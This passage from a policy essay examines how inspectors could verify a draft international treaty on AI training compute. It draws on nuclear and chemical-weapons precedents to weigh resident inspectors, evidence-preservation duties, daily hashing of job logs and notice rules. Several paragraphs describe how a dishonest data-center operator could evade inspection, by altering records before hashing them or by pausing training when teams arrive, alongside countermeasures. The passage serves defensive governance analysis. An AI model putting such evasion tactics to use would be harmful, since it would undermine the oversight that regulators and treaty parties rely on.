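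Governments already station inspectors at private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. In arms control, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factories or the vehicles. A similar post outside a data center could monitor its power, heat and cables without bringing foreigners near the machines. Scher and colleagues think this would provide some clues but probably not enough assurance.

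The number of inspectors needed depends on how much of the time they must be on site. Keeping one on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time staff once holidays and illness are included. With two on duty at each of 50 sites, the inspectorate would need about 500 people, compared with the 280 inspectors that the IAEA employed in 2021. If two inspectors per site worked only office hours, as few as 100 would be enough, but cameras and meters would have to monitor the sites at night.

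A threshold of 16 H100s would cover many more than 50 sites, since 16 of them cost only about $500,000 in 2025. The draft therefore requires states to move their chips into monitored sites within 120 days, and the technical body can ask them to reduce the number of sites further. It also allows different methods at different sites. A military data center might have more automatic equipment and fewer visits by foreigners, although other states could see this as unfair.

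AI companies have begun to accept a voluntary form of permanent presence. In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded outside evaluators, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed for the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. An evaluator who could see the job schedule would have a good chance of noticing an unexplained pause. But no treaty gives a rival government the right to send an evaluator or read the findings. The draft treaty would instead embed auditors from the American and Chinese governments in organisations with a high risk of carrying out forbidden research.

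### Notice that obliges the operator to preserve evidence

The notification could require the operator, from the moment it was sent, to keep all logs and checkpoints, and either leave running jobs alone or save their state before stopping them. Parties to American lawsuits have a similar duty to keep relevant evidence once they can expect a case. The CWC's exit rule also takes effect before the inspectors arrive, although it applies to the state, not the plant.

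An honest operator could do this easily. Storage on Lablup's cluster grew by about 9 terabytes a day, so keeping everything for 120 hours would take around 46 terabytes. A strict ban on stopping jobs would be harder to follow, because large runs break down every few hours and have to restart. It could also be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues let the technical body order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities during training, and the duty to preserve evidence should not prevent that. A rule that allows any job to stop, as long as the operator saves its state and records the reason, would avoid both problems.

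A dishonest operator would break this rule too, but the violation would be simpler to prove, because inspectors would only have to show that something was missing, not what the chips had computed. To show that something was missing, they need to know what existed at the time of the notification. The operator could send them a hash of its job list and storage index within an hour, although an hour is still long enough to run a prepared program that edits both before hashing them.

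Collecting hashes every day, whether or not an inspection was planned, would be safer. After receiving notice, the operator could then alter only the records made since the last hash without detection. Any older records that were false would have to have been falsified before they were hashed, when the operator did not know which days the inspectors would ask about.

Nuclear inspections have long relied on standing duties of this kind. The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, reprinted in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), require the state and the agency to agree in advance on a system of records for each facility. The state must then ensure that operating and accounting records are kept for at least two years. But governments were unwilling to give the agency much control over operations. Under the same rules, the agency may not ask a state to stop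 operating a facility unless the agency's governing board explicitly decides so, and inspectors may not direct staff to carry out particular operations. Under a similar rule, inspectors could not order a data center to keep a job running, so the treaty itself would have to include that duty.

### Whether the state could know before the operator

A state needs some warning to admit a team, but the operator does not need the same warning. The treaty could require two notices, the first giving the government only the inspectors' arrival airport and the second naming the site once they were on the road. Challenge inspections under the CWC already allow something similar, since the requesting state can name the country first and the location later.

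This could work against a company that was hiding a run from its own government. It would not work against a run that the government supported, because officials could warn the site as soon as they knew its name. Even the first message would give operators some warning. A country may have hundreds of OCPFs but only a handful of very large data centers, so each operator could assume that the inspectors might be coming to it.

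If the inspectorate kept the site secret, the operator could pause training whenever a team landed in the country, but it would lose time to every visit, including those to other sites. If the country received 20 teams a year, the limit that Scher and colleagues set for challenge inspections, and the operator stopped for 24 hours each time, it would lose 480 hours of training, or 5.5% of the year. Under OCPF terms, with two announced inspections a year, it would lose about 0.5%. The inspectorate could increase the loss under secrecy by sending more teams to sites with nothing to hide.

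The government would also have to be willing to keep a coming inspection secret from the data center. National authorities are used to telling chemical plants as soon as they can, so they would need clear orders to withhold the news. In the United States, the duty to give a company prompt written notice also applies to IAEA visits under the Additional Protocol, and Congress would have to write a different rule for data centers.

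### Consent, warrants and company secrets

A treaty cannot promise access within two hours if a company can refuse consent and a judge then has to issue a warrant. The CWC's negotiators accepted this for challenge inspections, where the inspected state must allow as much access as it can but may take account of constitutional limits on searches and of property rights. It may not use these limits to hide a breach, and if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. For challenge inspections, the draft by Scher and colleagues simply requires access within 24 hours, so an American government might be in breach because a court was slow.

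Governments could deal with this by making consent to inspection a condition of owning a large cluster, much as Belfield suggests making access to the most advanced chips depend on accepting oversight. The operator would then have agreed before it bought the hardware. It is uncertain whether American courts would accept such a condition for visits without notice.

Companies would still worry about what inspectors might see. The weights of a finished model are far easier to steal than a chemical process, because a thief who copies them has the whole product. The CWC's usual protections, such as covering equipment and logging off computers, would work poorly in a data center. A chemical plant can use them and still show inspectors its reactors, but a data center that logged off its computers would hide most of what the inspectors had come to check.

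Another CWC measure, random selection, could transfer more easily. In a challenge inspection, the state may ask inspectors to choose a percentage of the buildings at random instead of seeing them all. Belfield's check of randomly chosen chips or racks applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Inspectors could confirm that the monitoring was intact without reading the weights. Scher and colleagues add that inspectors at approved training runs may not remove data or storage devices, and that staff who need to see training data do so under supervision, with a log of what they open.

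Short notice makes secrets harder to protect because the company has less time to close off what inspectors may not see. If inspectors were there permanently, the company would have time to build proper partitions, but the inspectors would have months to learn how it works. Belfield says that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. He thinks an international AI agency would probably start among American allies, without China, partly because of concerns about Chinese espionage. Leaving China out would make frequent visits easier for American companies to accept, but the inspectors would have no right to enter a data center in China.
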